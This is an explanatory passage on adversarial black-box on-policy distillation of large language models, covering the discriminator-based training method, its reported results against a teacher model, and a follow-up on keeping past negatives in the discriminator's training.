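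*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversarial stage. The student writes its own responses, and a discriminator learns to score the teacher's response to a prompt higher than the student's. The student then uses reinforcement learning to raise its score. The discriminator scores a whole response, whereas GAIL's scores each state-action pair. Practice is also much easier than on a robot, because the next state is the existing text plus the new token. Both networks first have a warm-up, which for the student is ordinary fine-tuning, so the method extends cloning.

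Ye and colleagues found that their method consistently beat sequence-level distillation. A student with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a test set of chat prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o, awarded the scores and may favour certain styles of writing. The average quality scores are evidence of better responses to chat prompts, but they do not measure how varied the student's responses are or how well its probabilities match the teacher's.

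The discriminator's changing reward causes problems here as well. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student responses the discriminator trains on. If it trains only on the latest ones, it may no longer penalise a mistake that the student recently stopped making, and the student can then make it again. The proposed remedy keeps some comparisons in the discriminator's training over time, while the student still learns from fresh responses.
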